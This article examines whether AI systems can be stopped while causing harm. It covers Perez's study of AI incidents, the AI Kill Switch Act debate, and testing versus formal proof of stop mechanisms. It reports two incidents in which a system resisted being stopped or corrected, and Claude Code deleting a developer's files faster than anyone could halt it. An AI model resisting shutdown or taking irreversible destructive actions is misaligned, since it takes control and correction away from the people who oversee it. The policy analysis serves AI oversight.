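Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, argues that the main obstacle to stopping harmful AI is legal. He studied the 1,480 incidents recorded by May 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He used 80 to develop rules for classifying incidents, then had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex classify the other 1,400 independently. He excluded cases in which AI was only incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

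In 972 of these, or 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm, although a stop was possible in all of them. In 340, somebody had a way to stop the system and didn't use it. In the other 632, the missing element was technology in 126 cases and legal authority in 506, by Perez's classification. Where legal authority was missing, the technical means existed but nobody had the power to require their use.

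Agentic systems, which in Perez's coding include self-driving cars and patrolling robots, look very different. (The first two figures in the right-hand column follow from percentages and totals that Perez reports.)

| Outcome | All incidents | Agentic systems |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 241 | 38 |
| Stop available but not used | 340 | 47 |
| Technology missing | 126 | 30 |
| Legal authority missing | 506 | 5 |
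| Total | 1,213 | 120 |

For agents, the most common failure was that nobody used the available stop, and missing legal authority was rare. Perez acknowledges that technical gaps outnumber legal ones among agents. These figures provide little evidence about software agents, because most of the agentic incidents involved physical harm and only six of the 30 technical gaps concerned software agents. In the whole set, Perez found only two incidents in which a system resisted being stopped or corrected, one involving a robotaxi and the other a chatbot.

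The legal finding for AI in general also depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez decided in advance to count harms from AI-generated content spread on platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. Excluding those 249 cases would lower the share of legal gaps from 80% to 67%. Counting them as technical gaps, on the ground that nobody can reliably screen such content beforehand, would lower it to 41%. Perez's own check reverses only the 78 cases in which the rule settled a disagreement between the models, and gives a legal share of at least 68%.

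"Legal authority" is also an unclear category, since a company that runs a harmful system can usually switch it off without anyone's permission. The models agreed on whether such a stop was feasible in only 60% of incidents, compared with 80% on what had stopped the system.

The 80% figure for unstopped incidents is more robust, and it barely changes when Perez uses only the cases that both models coded identically. But a database of harms leaves out many systems that somebody stopped in time. Perez also doesn't count withdrawing a system after the harm is complete as stopping it, so a crash that is over in a second counts as a failure to stop.

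### Whether a mandated kill switch would work

Critics of a mandate doubt there is anything to switch off. Powerful AI systems run across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*, claims that a switch would cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. Even Newsom said when he signed his order that the term "kill switch" "means a lot of things, depending on who you talk to" (quoted in The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework*).

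Supporters answer that no law guarantees that developers can shut their systems down. One of them also predicts, in a press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, that developers who can stop their agents will win customers in higher-stakes markets.

A developer can turn off a model that it hosts itself, as Anthropic did in June. The AI Kill Switch Act would mostly require this, so that part of the bill looks workable. Finding everything that is still running is harder. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's staff reported a full shutdown and then found one more version running. If the bill had been in force, OpenAI could have sent the government a false confirmation in good faith.

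The bill also does little about programs an agent has already launched on a customer's machine, or about copies of a model that other people run. Perez notes that none of its measures covers servers, processors or the power supply. He proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at each point where somebody could halt it, and a public emergency power over that infrastructure.

He also suggests that the law delay some irreversible actions, for example by holding a transfer before it settles or keeping deleted files recoverable. This may be his most useful suggestion for fast agents, because no official could have ordered Claude Code to stop before it finished deleting a developer's files.

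### Testing or proof

None of these laws, proposals or standards requires a formal proof that a system will stop. The EU Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen beforehand, which at best yields a distributional guarantee. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, officials would use audits, system records or inspections to verify that a company had obeyed an order, while California's panel wants a demonstration.

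Relying on tests instead of proof is reasonable for a whole agent, since nobody could supply the proof, and a drill can reveal a forgotten copy of the agent that a proof about the harness would not cover. But a test's reliability depends on who runs it. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI companies to get more work, CalMatters reports. The panel therefore suggests that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors instead of letting companies choose their own.

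Regulators could accept a formal proof as evidence of compliance where one is feasible, as they already do in aviation. DO-333, a supplement to the main standard for aircraft software, lets manufacturers replace some tests with formal analysis if they justify the method and its assumptions. Under a similar rule for AI, regulators could accept a proof that an agent's harness releases no payments after a stop command, and require drills for everything the proof doesn't cover.
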